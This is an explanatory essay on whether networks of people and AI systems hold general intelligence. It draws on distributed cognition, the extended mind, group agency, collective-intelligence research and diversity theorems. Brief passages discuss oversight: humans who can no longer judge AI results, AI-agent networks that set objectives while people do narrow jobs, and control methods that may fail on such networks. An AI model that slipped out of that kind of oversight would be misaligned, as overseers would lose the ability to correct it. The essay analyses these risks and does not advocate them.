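# Whether Human-AI Collectives Can Remain the Locus of Intelligence as AI Scales

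## The claim that general intelligence belongs to networks of people and machines

Some researchers hold that general intelligence, the ability to perform well across a very wide range of cognitive tasks, including new ones, belongs primarily to networks of people and machines. They think a laboratory, a company or a whole economy in which people and AI systems work on the same problems already has, or will be the first to have, the general intelligence that many AI companies hope to build into a single system.

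A research team of five scientists and a few dozen AI agents is a fair everyday example. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, such as searching, writing and running code or calling on other programs, without a person's instruction for each step. Suppose the scientists notice that a standard method fails on one kind of data and decide that the problem is worth a few months' work. The agents review earlier attempts and propose forty fixes. The scientists reject thirty, some for good reasons and some on a hunch. The agents code the other ten, run the experiments overnight and tabulate the errors. The next morning, the scientists use the results to choose what to try next. The resulting paper is better than the scientists would have managed without the agents. Anyone who holds the network view will credit the whole team, while a sceptic will ask how much worse the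 paper would have been without the scientists.

### What the terms mean

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most abstract definition of general intelligence, as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) uses this definition as a theoretical anchor, though the test can't actually be run. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes something closer to an exam. It splits general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. For each faculty, it would compare an AI system's performance with the scores of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

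Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an artificial system with general intelligence at about human level. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Legg coined it independently in 2001. Researchers still choose different standards for human level. Genewein and colleagues use the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten equally weighted components taken from a psychological theory of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27 percent on that scale and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

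All of these yardsticks compare one system with individual people, which requires deciding where that system ends. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the parts may be hard to separate and because a bare model's score would give users little information about the product they get. They accept the odd consequence that a model's measured intelligence goes up when engineers build better software around it. This reasoning isn't obviously limited to machines, so if a search tool counts as part of the system, a human colleague might too.

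A human-AI collective consists of people and AI systems whose exchanges jointly produce answers, decisions or products, so a hundred office workers who each use a chatbot for their own tasks form a hundred pairs rather than one larger collective. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) treats a group's capacity to pursue its goal as a product of how the members connect, what each contributes and how information moves between them. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) points out that proponents of "hybrid intelligence", a related term, waver between treating AI as a tool that extends human plans and treating it as a thinking agent in its own right.

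The locus of intelligence is the part or parts of a system on which its success at cognitive tasks depends. A member of the collective can be outside the locus. If the five scientists discard fixes at random, they still belong to the team and their names still go on the paper, but the quality of the result no longer depends on their thinking. Most of the disagreement about the network view comes from this difference between belonging to a collective and being a part its success depends on.

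### Three versions of the claim

Defenders of the network view make different claims. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, makes one about the present. In a November 2025 talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because each can do things no individual can. Twelve days later, at the Columbia Data Science Institute, he added markets to the list and said "we are the superintelligence". One of his examples is Kaizen, the system of continuous improvement that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave line workers selected information about the wider production process, and the workers used it to improve their own step without having to understand everything that goes into a car.

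Superintelligence usually means ability far above the human level in every area, but Weyl uses a different standard. He cares less about whether a system completes tasks as a person would than about whether it monitors itself and responds to new information according to its own logic. Firms and democracies may meet this standard and still not perform well at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most of his examples also predate computers, so they are more direct evidence about groups of people than about groups of people and AI.

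In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas predict that the next jump in intelligence will come from eight billion people dealing with hundreds of billions, eventually trillions, of AI agents. They call the usual picture of an "intelligence explosion", in which one AI system sets off runaway growth in intelligence by improving itself over and over, "almost certainly wrong". Earlier jumps, they argue, came from new social units rather than better individual brains: larger primate groups, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, and the accounting system was in that sense more intelligent than he was.

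"Crucially, humans remain in the loop," they write, but they say little about why people would have to. One of their main pieces of evidence involves no people. They found something like a debate among several points of view in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in text before answering, and they attribute the models' advantage on hard problems to this debate. That supports the idea that good reasoning is social, but it would support it just as well in a society made up entirely of machines.

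In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, AI researchers at Meta, recommend building AI that does research with people, so that each side improves the other, rather than AI that improves itself alone. The shared work would run from choosing the problem to designing experiments, analysing errors and writing up, much as in the team of five above. They think this route is both faster and safer. The recommendation is in some tension with their forecast that AI will in the long run surpass people "in all task metrics, and by a large margin". They also envision a world in which people are always a necessary part of decision-making. For both the forecast and this vision to hold, people would have to be necessary for some reason other than superior skill at any task.

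All six writers held positions at Microsoft, Google or Meta when they made this argument, and companies that sell AI have an interest in presenting it as a partner.

### Older forms of the idea

The idea is much older than current AI systems. Peter Russell introduced the term "global brain" in a 1982 book of that name, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen gave it a technical form. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), Heylighen cited Wikipedia, whose editors coordinate by revising one another's text, mostly without ever meeting. In a later interview with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, published by the technology institute IEET, he defined the global brain as a collective intelligence of all people on the planet together with the technology that helps them process information. Goertzel's own version gave people a less secure place. In the 1990s, in *The Emergence of Global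 Web Intelligence*, he had forecast a Web mind that would first exist apart from people and only later absorb most of them.

Heylighen and Goertzel's earlier argument about freedom resembles the present dispute. Heylighen compared the global brain to a search engine that offers a ranked list. Users can study the options or take the first one, so they keep as much choice as they want. Goertzel suspected that people would feel just as free while a well-organised system steered them, and that few would go on wanting to choose. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) has since revived the idea of a global brain in response to chatbots. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, she argues that people are becoming nodes in planet-wide AI networks with which they exchange information, and that the usual methods for controlling AI may not work on such networks.

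Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), listed networks and organisations among the paths to greater-than-human intelligence, alongside AI and brain enhancement. His definition of a collective superintelligence, as given on the EA Forum, is a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Weyl's firms and democracies cannot meet this definition, because they are among the current systems that a superintelligence would have to outperform. In *SRG 4*, an online reading group on the book, one participant argued that a team of people with better and better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

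Thomas Malone, who founded MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, gave the most practical version of this claim in *Superminds* (2018). In a later article for Singapore Management University, he defined superminds as groups of individuals who act together in ways that seem intelligent. Malone argued that, long before anyone builds general AI, people can put "computers in the group", with machines contributing knowledge and specialised skills while people supply the general intelligence. That division of labour was right for the AI of 2018, but it has become more outdated than the rest of his case.

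### Two rivals

The network view competes with the expectation that general intelligence will arrive in a single AI system. Even people who study that prospect measure it against groups. Genewein and colleagues use the term artificial superintelligence only for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They also allow that one such system might consist of millions of copies running in parallel, which makes an individual hard to distinguish from a society.

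The other rival is a society of AI agents with few people in it or none. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this patchwork AGI, meaning general ability that arises from many agents with different skills, though no single agent is general. They allow for people who do narrow jobs for the network while the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work. Such a network differs from the kind Evans and colleagues have in mind in how much the people decide, so counting the people may not be enough to tell the two apart.

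### How capable AI is now, and why the answer matters

By December 2026 it is easy to imagine AI doing some hard tasks without human partners. Among the examples Genewein and colleagues list, AI constructed a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. AI also translated the 500,000-line code of the programming tool Bun into another language in under two weeks, and it found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand Linux kernel flaws of a kind that lets an ordinary user take over a machine. AI agents are less good at working together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) report in *Organizing Intelligence* that OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents on open mathematical problems found it hard to get them to divide the labour, and that in training the agents easily settle into each working alone.

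What people still contribute matters for safety because much oversight relies on their judgement. Oversight means checking AI outputs or actions with the power to correct or stop them. Defenders of the network view rely on some form of it. In the Harvard Gazette report, Weyl warns that digital systems cut off from people lack the feedback that would keep them stable. Evans and colleagues want institutions in which people and AI systems check one another, and Weston and Foerster rely on human researchers to steer. A person who can no longer tell a good result from a bad one may still have the power to stop the machine but not know when to use it.

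### Coming first and lasting

Whether a collective of people and machines was the first general intelligence is a question about history and, to a fair extent, definitions. Even if the answer is yes, that doesn't settle whether people will stay in the locus of intelligence as AI improves, which depends on what they can add to much stronger machines. An economic model by Imas and colleagues shows why the two questions are separate.

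In their illustrative economy a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Imas and colleagues average each skill over everyone in a firm, which gives $\bar{y}_1$ for coding and $\bar{y}_2$ for writing, and combine the two results by a harmonic mean into one figure for competence, $L$:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

Low scores weigh heavily in this kind of average, so a coder or a writer alone reaches only 1.8. Together they average 5 at both skills, so their competence is 5. An AI system that scored 3 at both would beat either of them alone but lose to the pair.

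The pair may lose its lead because skilled people are scarce, while anyone who can pay for the computing can copy an AI agent. The model has a separate number for how well a firm's members coordinate. When it is below 1, output per worker peaks at some firm size and then falls, which is roughly what happens in human organisations. When it is above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, and large firms staffed mostly by AI can drive out the human ones. Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts, and they leave open whether AI will cross that threshold.

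Genewein and colleagues precisely define the end of the human contribution as the point where an AI system performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence but decline to adopt it, partly because getting results that people find worthwhile from such a system would still require people.

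## When people and their tools count as one thinking system

The claim that a network of people and machines can be intelligent draws on distributed cognition, an older idea from cognitive science that a system of people, tools and records can think. Edwin Hutchins gave a detailed example in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995). Hutchins is a cognitive scientist and pilot who had watched crews at work on more than 100 airline flights.

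### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

A wing shaped for fast flight does not give enough lift at landing speed, so as an airliner slows, the crew extends slats and flaps, panels that enlarge the wing, in stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. Extending the panels too early puts a heavy air load on them, while extending them too late may cause the aircraft to stall and drop. Pilots call setting these speeds a "killer" item because missing it can cause a fatal accident.

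Hutchins describes how the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 set their speeds for landing. One pilot flies while the other handles the radio, the aircraft's systems and the checklists. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is little else to do, the second pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a display. In Hutchins's example the weight is 121,600 pounds, so the pilot opens a booklet of printed cards to the card for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card gives a minimum speed of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. The second pilot reads the numbers aloud and the flying pilot repeats them. Each pilot then slides small pointers, called speed bugs, to those numbers on the rim of an airspeed dial.

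Ten or fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow. When the needle on the dial nears a bug, the flying pilot calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the handle. Neither has to recall the number 177, because they can see that the needle is close to the marker. On the final approach they watch an orange bug that marks the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of the target. The engineers chose that width to make the bug easy to find without hiding more than one large tick mark, and never planned for pilots to use it this way.

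| Part of the cockpit | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight display | The aircraft's current weight | Updates continuously |
| Booklet of cards | Safe speeds for every weight | The life of the aircraft |
| The card on view | This landing's weight and speeds | The rest of the flight |
| Speed bugs | The same speeds, as positions on a dial | This approach |
| Spoken numbers | The speeds, and later any departure from the target | Only while someone is speaking |
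| The pilots' memories | What each bug means, and perhaps some of the numbers | Unknown |

Speed bugs give pilots an easier task, judging a distance by eye. Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call them memory aids, as people usually do, because the pilots' memories are no better with the bugs than without them. He describes the bugs as "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds". By memory he means that a system creates a representation, saves it and uses it later to organise what it does. The cockpit does all of this only as a whole, since a pilot has to select the page in the booklet, and the pilots may have forgotten the numbers by the time they need them. A complete theory of how each pilot remembers would therefore leave out most of how the speeds get from the booklet to the flaps.

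Much of the system's reliability also comes from how its parts work together. The card shows the weight as well as the speeds, and it usually sits a few inches below the weight display, so either pilot can quickly see if the other has picked the wrong card.

Hutchins based this account on manuals, flights and simulator recordings, and he calls it somewhat stylised. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, a later article, argues that it falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system. It can also be hard to say where such a system ends. Hutchins had earlier studied the teams that navigate US Navy ships. In a forum thread on that work, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, someone who had watched such teams from 1972 to 1987 recognised the description but said it left out a second team elsewhere on the ship, which plots the position by radar as a comparison and backup.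 The conclusion also depends on Hutchins's definition of memory. Anyone who thinks only a mind can remember could accept every step of the procedure and still deny that a cockpit remembers.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked where a single person's mind stops. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, instead of imagining the turn. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer. If the implant's work would count as thinking, they see no good reason to treat the same work on a screen differently.

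Under what philosophers call the parity principle, a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it does something we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers then apply this rule to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. A man with exactly the same brain as Otto who had written 51st Street by mistake would have walked to 51st Street. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers this step, from processing outside the head to beliefs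 outside the head, the more contentious part of their argument.

A notebook qualifies only if its owner relies on it much as Otto relies on his. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and automatically accepts what he finds. He also wrote the information down because he had consciously accepted it, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this last condition is necessary. They thought the internet of 1998 would fail to meet several of these conditions for most people. A spouse, an accountant or a collaborator might meet them on some subjects, so one person's mind could in principle include part of another's.

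### Connection and membership

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that a close connection does not make one thing part of another. They begin their objection with a joke in which Clark is asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answers that "it was coupled to the mathematician". Nerve cells, for instance, make muscles contract, but nobody thinks they are part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa call the step from "connected to a mind" to "part of a mind" the coupling-constitution fallacy.

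Adams and Aizawa think that what goes on inside a thing determines whether it thinks. They propose that thinking consists of certain kinds of causal process involving meanings that don't depend on people's agreement. A thought about a tree has such a meaning, whereas a stop sign means "stop" only because people have agreed that it does. The writing in Otto's notebook also gets its meaning from agreement. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so their test is a proposal too.

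The joke is less damaging than it looks, because Clark and Chalmers attribute the thinking to the connected pair. No single brain cell thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet brain cells are parts of something that does. The muscle example is harder to answer, because that requires a reason to treat a person and a notebook as one thinking system rather than two linked things, only one of which thinks. The parity principle supplies a reason, since the notebook plays the role of a memory, but it will persuade only someone who already believes that a thing's role matters more than what is inside it.

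Clark also objected to the test itself. People can solve a problem about sets by picturing overlapping circles, and although the overlap has its meaning by convention, the picturing is clearly part of thinking. Adams and Aizawa replied that convention fixes what circles on paper mean, but the mental image may get its meaning differently. Clark also suggested that science might find common laws for stored information in brains and notebooks. Adams and Aizawa thought the evidence was against this, noting that brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while DVD players, cell phones and other consumer devices cannot. Machines can now do all of these things, though perhaps differently from brains, so the list no longer supports the distinction between brains and devices.

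Lassiter and Kagan (2013) argue in *The coupling-constitution fallacy* that the charge of fallacy fails, and *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) still treats the boundary as contested. Even a reader who sides with Clark can use Adams and Aizawa's warning, because an employee connected to an AI system all day may still be outside the locus of intelligence.

### Who is extending whom

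In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether an AI system could have an extended mind of its own. They describe "Digital Andy", a chatbot that answers questions in Clark's manner. They collected 58 of his publications, almost a million words, in a searchable store. When a user types a question, an app finds the relevant passages and gives them to one of OpenAI's GPT models, which writes the answer. The store seems to do for the model what the notebook does for Otto.

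They noticed two differences. First, the model had evidently learned a good deal of Clark's philosophy in training and could answer some questions fairly well without the store. They decided that this need not matter as long as the model used the passages, since Inga could also choose to use a notebook. The second difference troubled them more. Otto opens his own notebook, but the app, rather than the model, looks things up in the store. The app also receives the question, calls the model and displays the answer, so one could just as well treat the model as an extension of the app. They concluded that Digital Andy probably doesn't count as an extended system, although they disagreed about how much this problem matters. Newer AI agents that decide when to search or run a program avoid this problem.

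The same question applies to people who work with such agents. A person who asks a chatbot for a fact is in Otto's position, but when an agent runs a project for several days and occasionally messages a person for a missing detail, the agent is in Otto's position and the person is in the notebook's. Under the theory of the extended mind, the second case could count as an AI system extended by a human being.

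In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, Clark predicts that we will "routinely extend our minds" with personal AI, provided that the outside information is properly integrated with what the brain knows. According to New Scientist, he also worries about what happens during outages to people who rely on these services.

Chatbots do not fit the original conditions well. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note that Otto does not fact-check his notebook, whereas a sensible user does check a chatbot, because it can sound confident when it is wrong. They conclude that a person who uses a chatbot well is consulting it rather than extending their mind with it. They prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's looser term for such tools, "AI extender", which does not require automatic trust. A chatbot also writes things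 its user has never seen, while Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote in it. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate term for writing and drawing with generative AI, partly because neither "intention" nor "extension" seems to cover it.

### When a group is an agent

The extended mind is centred on a person, or perhaps an AI system. Distributed cognition needs no centre. Hutchins follows the information in a cockpit from the weight display to the flaps and gives neither pilot a special place. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes the two theories in the same way. A group agent differs from both because it is a group with goals or opinions of its own, and it acts on them. Remembering can be distributed across a cockpit without the cockpit having any goals that the pilots lack.

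The best-known philosophical account of group agents is *Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit. In a standard example, three judges must decide whether a woman owes damages, which she does only if she had a valid contract and broke it. Judge Ames thinks both are true. Judge Brown thinks the contract was valid but she kept to it. Judge Cole thinks she broke its terms but it was never valid. Two of the three judges hold that the contract was valid, two that she broke it, and two that she owes nothing, so a court that adopted every majority view would contradict itself. To be consistent, the court needs a procedure that will sometimes give it an opinion most of its judges reject. List and Pettit treat groups that can form consistent opinions this way, and act on them, as agents in their own right.

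Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use a purely behavioural test. They count a group as an agent when treating it as one rational decision-maker with a goal correctly predicts what it does, including what it does after someone changes its members. They compare a detailed model of the members with a simple model in which the group is a single agent. In simplified notation, the simple model is a faithful summary if

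$$P_{\text{members}}(\tau(V);\, y) = P_{\text{group}}(V^*;\, \omega(y))$$

Here $V$ is everything that happens in the detailed model, and $\tau$ condenses it into the terms of the simple model, whose variables are $V^*$. A change to the members, such as new preferences, is written $y$, and $\omega$ translates it into a change to the single imagined agent. For every change under consideration, changing the members and then condensing the result must give the same probabilities as making the translated change to the single agent. Almost anything would pass as an agent that is indifferent to all outcomes, so such trivial cases are excluded, and the agent's behaviour must also vary with its circumstances.

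Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards. An "actor" chooses the action that a "critic" scores most highly, and the critic tries to predict the real reward as accurately as it can. Neither part aims to get the real reward, but they prove that, in a one-step version, the pair acts exactly like a single agent that does. The critic does not appear in the single-agent model, although the pair could not work without it.

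One simulation divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, each of which voted on how much to pollute. It then changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well the results could be predicted by treating each country as one agent. When countries chose the median vote, this method cut the prediction error by 89 percent compared with assuming that nothing would change. Under a more elaborate voting system, which charges people for the effect of their votes on others, it cut the error by 95 percent. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the prediction was 9 percent worse than assuming no change. The simulation is deliberately simple, but it suggests that whether a group behaves like an agent depends heavily on how it combines its members' wishes.

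### Three hard cases

Distributed cognition does not require each person to understand the whole system, so it can include the Sumerian scribe in Evans and colleagues' argument, who did not understand the wider role of his grain accounts. A pilot who matches a plane's weight of 121,600 pounds to the right card gets safe speeds without calculating them, because someone else has already worked them out and printed them. The scribe may likewise have supplied accurate entries that the wider system needed. If he relied on his tablets as Otto relies on the notebook, they could also have extended his memory, but only for amounts of grain. It would be a stretch to say that they gave him beliefs about the economy. Whether the institution he served was an agent depends on how it made decisions, which we cannot determine from his accounts alone.

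A firm is a good example of distributed cognition but a poor example of an extended mind. A manager may trust the accountant as Otto trusts his notebook, but nobody in a large firm trusts all the rest of the firm that way. A firm may also be a group agent if its procedures turn many opinions into fairly consistent decisions. If it instead lets whichever executive is in the room decide each question, it looks more like the simulated countries with a random dictator.

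An analyst who pastes chatbot answers into reports without reading them is the most awkward case for the extended mind. He always has the chatbot to hand and accepts everything it gives him, so on availability and trust he resembles Otto more closely than a careful user does. But the information has no effect on him. If someone changes the address in Otto's notebook, Otto walks to a different street. If the chatbot gives a different answer, the analyst still just pastes it in, and he can hardly believe an answer he has never read. He is still part of a system that distributes cognitive work, since he chooses the question and moves the text from one window to another. The pilot who reads speeds aloud also passes on someone else's numbers, but he can see the weight display and notice that the card is wrong.

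### What the theory allows

Weyl and Evans and colleagues have good reason to credit a system with abilities that its members lack. The cockpit can keep track of speeds that both pilots have forgotten, and the actor and critic together pursue a reward that neither pursues alone. Showing that a system has general intelligence takes a further argument, because a system can land an aircraft reliably and still be useless at nearly everything else.

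These theories are much less help in finding the locus of intelligence. Hutchins's description includes the pilots, the booklet and the bugs, but it doesn't measure how much each contributes. Clark and Chalmers come closer when they observe that taking away a tool lowers performance, as taking away part of the brain would. But comparing how much a person and an AI system contribute requires removing or replacing each of them and seeing what changes.

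The theories also don't require people. The actor and critic are both programs, and Digital Andy's possible successors are AI systems with their own notebooks. In the 1990s, the crews of some airliners already looked up their approach speeds on a flight computer instead of in a booklet. If the computer also set the speed bugs, monitored the airspeed needle and moved the flaps, a cockpit without pilots would still remember its speeds by Hutchins's definition.

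## What makes a group intelligent, with and without AI members

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to perform well across many kinds of task, which is broader than a cockpit's ability to keep track of landing speeds. Researchers modelled the idea on individual intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others, so one number, now called *g*, predicts fairly well how someone will do on a test they haven't taken yet. Most team researchers did not expect the same of groups, and thought a team that was good at writing reports might well be bad at solving equations.

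### One score for a whole group

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues gave groups something like an IQ test. In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, a shopping plan and a typing exercise. Each group then played checkers against a computer.

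Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that scores rise and fall exactly in step. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could explain many scores. The first factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43 percent of the variation, and the next for only 18 percent. In tests of individuals, the first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 percent. A group's *c* correlated at 0.52 with its performance at checkers, compared with only 0.18 for the average intelligence of its members and 0.13 for that of its most intelligent member. With 40 groups, neither of the last two correlations is distinguishable from zero.

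The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and found a first factor of almost the same size, 44 percent. This time the final task was to design a house, garage and pool with limited materials under strict building codes. When 63 people did it alone, the more intelligent ones did better, with a correlation of 0.33. In groups, *c* significantly predicted performance, but members' average intelligence did not.

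Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*. Across both studies, the members' average intelligence predicted it only weakly (0.15). Groups had a higher *c* if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and a lower one if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41 for unequal turns). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test. These are correlations, so they don't show that making a quiet member talk more would raise a group's score. The eyes test is also imprecise because many people score near the top of it, as *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out.

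### How general the factor is

Even in the first study, *c* correlated much more strongly with some tasks than with others. The correlation was 0.86 for the visual puzzles but 0.38 for brainstorming, so *c* accounted for about 14 percent (0.38 squared) of the differences in brainstorming performance.

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) objected mainly to this kind of weakness. They reanalysed six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also thought two features of the data had inflated the correlations. Some groups seemed to have made little effort, which would lower their scores on every task, and the data were nested, with individuals inside groups. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018) that the data supported neither explanation, though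 they agreed that the measures needed improvement.

The results of attempts to repeat the finding differ by research team. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples with 1,359 groups and found that Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the factor every time, while every attempt by other researchers failed in part or completely. For example, Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, found no such factor in groups that worked together by computer. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* reports, though, that Woolley's collaborators had found one in groups that communicated only by text, where it accounted for 41 percent of the variation.

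Both sides could have done good work and still produced this pattern. Barlow and Dennis used only a few tasks, including choosing students for a university, and Rowe and colleagues note that such tasks have no record as tests of intelligence. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta did find a strong first factor, but they disagree with Woolley about what it measures. They attributed about 80 percent of the differences between groups to the members' IQs.

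The largest analysis supporting a general factor of collective intelligence is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), in which Riedl, Kim and colleagues pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. They found strong support for the factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than the skill of its members or the mix of people in it. But all 22 studies were the team's own, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) observe in *High-performing teams*, so pooling them could not show whether outsiders would get the same result. In Rowe's own study of 29 student groups, two factors fitted the data better than one. That study is small, but the general factor's original proponents have also moved towards a more complicated model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed a dataset of the same size, also from 22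 studies, and favoured a hierarchy with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning.

Some groups seem to be better than others at a range of fairly similar tasks, partly because of how they work together. Researchers still dispute whether groups have one general ability distinct from their members' own intelligence. This dispute applies to any study that uses Woolley's approach, including *Superminds Test* (2026), which adopts it for societies of AI agents.

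### Why different errors help

Woolley's groups talked to one another. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) distinguishes this kind of collaboration from the "wisdom of crowds", in which someone collects independent judgements and combines them, often by averaging. The wisdom of crowds is simpler, and an exact formula gives the group's gain from it.

Suppose $n$ people guess a number whose true value is $\theta$. Person $i$ guesses $g_i$, and the average guess is $\bar{g}$. The diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page made well known, is

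$$(\bar{g}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-\theta)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-\bar{g})^2$$

The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus the variance of the guesses, which measures how widely they spread around their average.

If the true value is 100 and three members guess 80, 110 and 125, their errors are −20, 10 and 25. The squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The average guess is 105, and the three guesses differ from it by −25, 5 and 20. The squares of these differences are 625, 25 and 400, which average 350. By the theorem, the squared error of the average guess is 375 − 350 = 25, which matches its actual error of 5. The average guess is closer than the best individual guess, which was off by 10, because the low guess cancels most of the error in the high ones.

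The proof is short. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the average guess plus the difference between the average guess and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term. The differences from the average guess add up to zero across the group, so the cross terms cancel when averaged. Rearranging the remaining terms gives the formula.

The theorem is algebra, so it holds for any set of guesses, but it does not imply that adding a dissenter will help. If a fourth person guesses 200, the variance rises from 350 to about 1,955, but the average squared error rises even more, and the group's squared error goes from 25 to about 827. A fourth guess of 85 instead brings the average to exactly 100, although 85 is a worse guess than the 110 already in the group. A new member helps if their errors offset the group's existing errors, even if they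 are less accurate than the best member.

Discussion can destroy this advantage. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* reviews research finding that people who see one another's estimates tend to converge, which narrows the range of opinion, raises the group's error and makes its members overconfident. Woolley's equal turn-taking may help for a related reason, since a group in which one person does all the talking has little to offset that person's errors.

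### A thousand copies

A firm can cheaply add members to a group by running more copies of the same AI model. Suppose the guess of 110 in the example came from a model, and the firm adds 97 copies that also guess 110. The group now has 100 members. Its average guess moves from 105 to 109.85, its variance falls from 350 to about 11, and its squared error rises from 25 to about 97. The error rises because the other two members' guesses, which had kept the average closer to the truth, now carry little weight.

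Real copies of a language model do not give identical answers, because their words are sampled partly at random. Averaging many answers from one model removes the random part of its error but not the part that all copies share, so the thousandth copy improves the average much less than the second. How much a different model or a person would add depends on how strongly their errors correlate with the first model's.

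Copies of an AI model can still be useful when they do different work. A hundred copies can read a hundred papers, or try a hundred approaches to a proof where only one needs to work. The formula applies to averaging the copies' answers, which improves little on a single copy's answer.

### Does diversity trump ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their model, solvers look for the highest point on a circle of many points with random heights. Each solver knows only three step lengths, for example 2, 5 and 9. It tries them in turn, moves whenever the new point is higher, and stops when none of them leads upwards. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one stopped, until nobody can find a higher point.

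Hong and Page ranked the solvers by how well they did alone, then compared a team of the best with a team picked at random. The random team tended to do better because the best solvers had similar sets of steps and got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a random team from a large enough pool will almost certainly outperform a team of the best individuals, a result often summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

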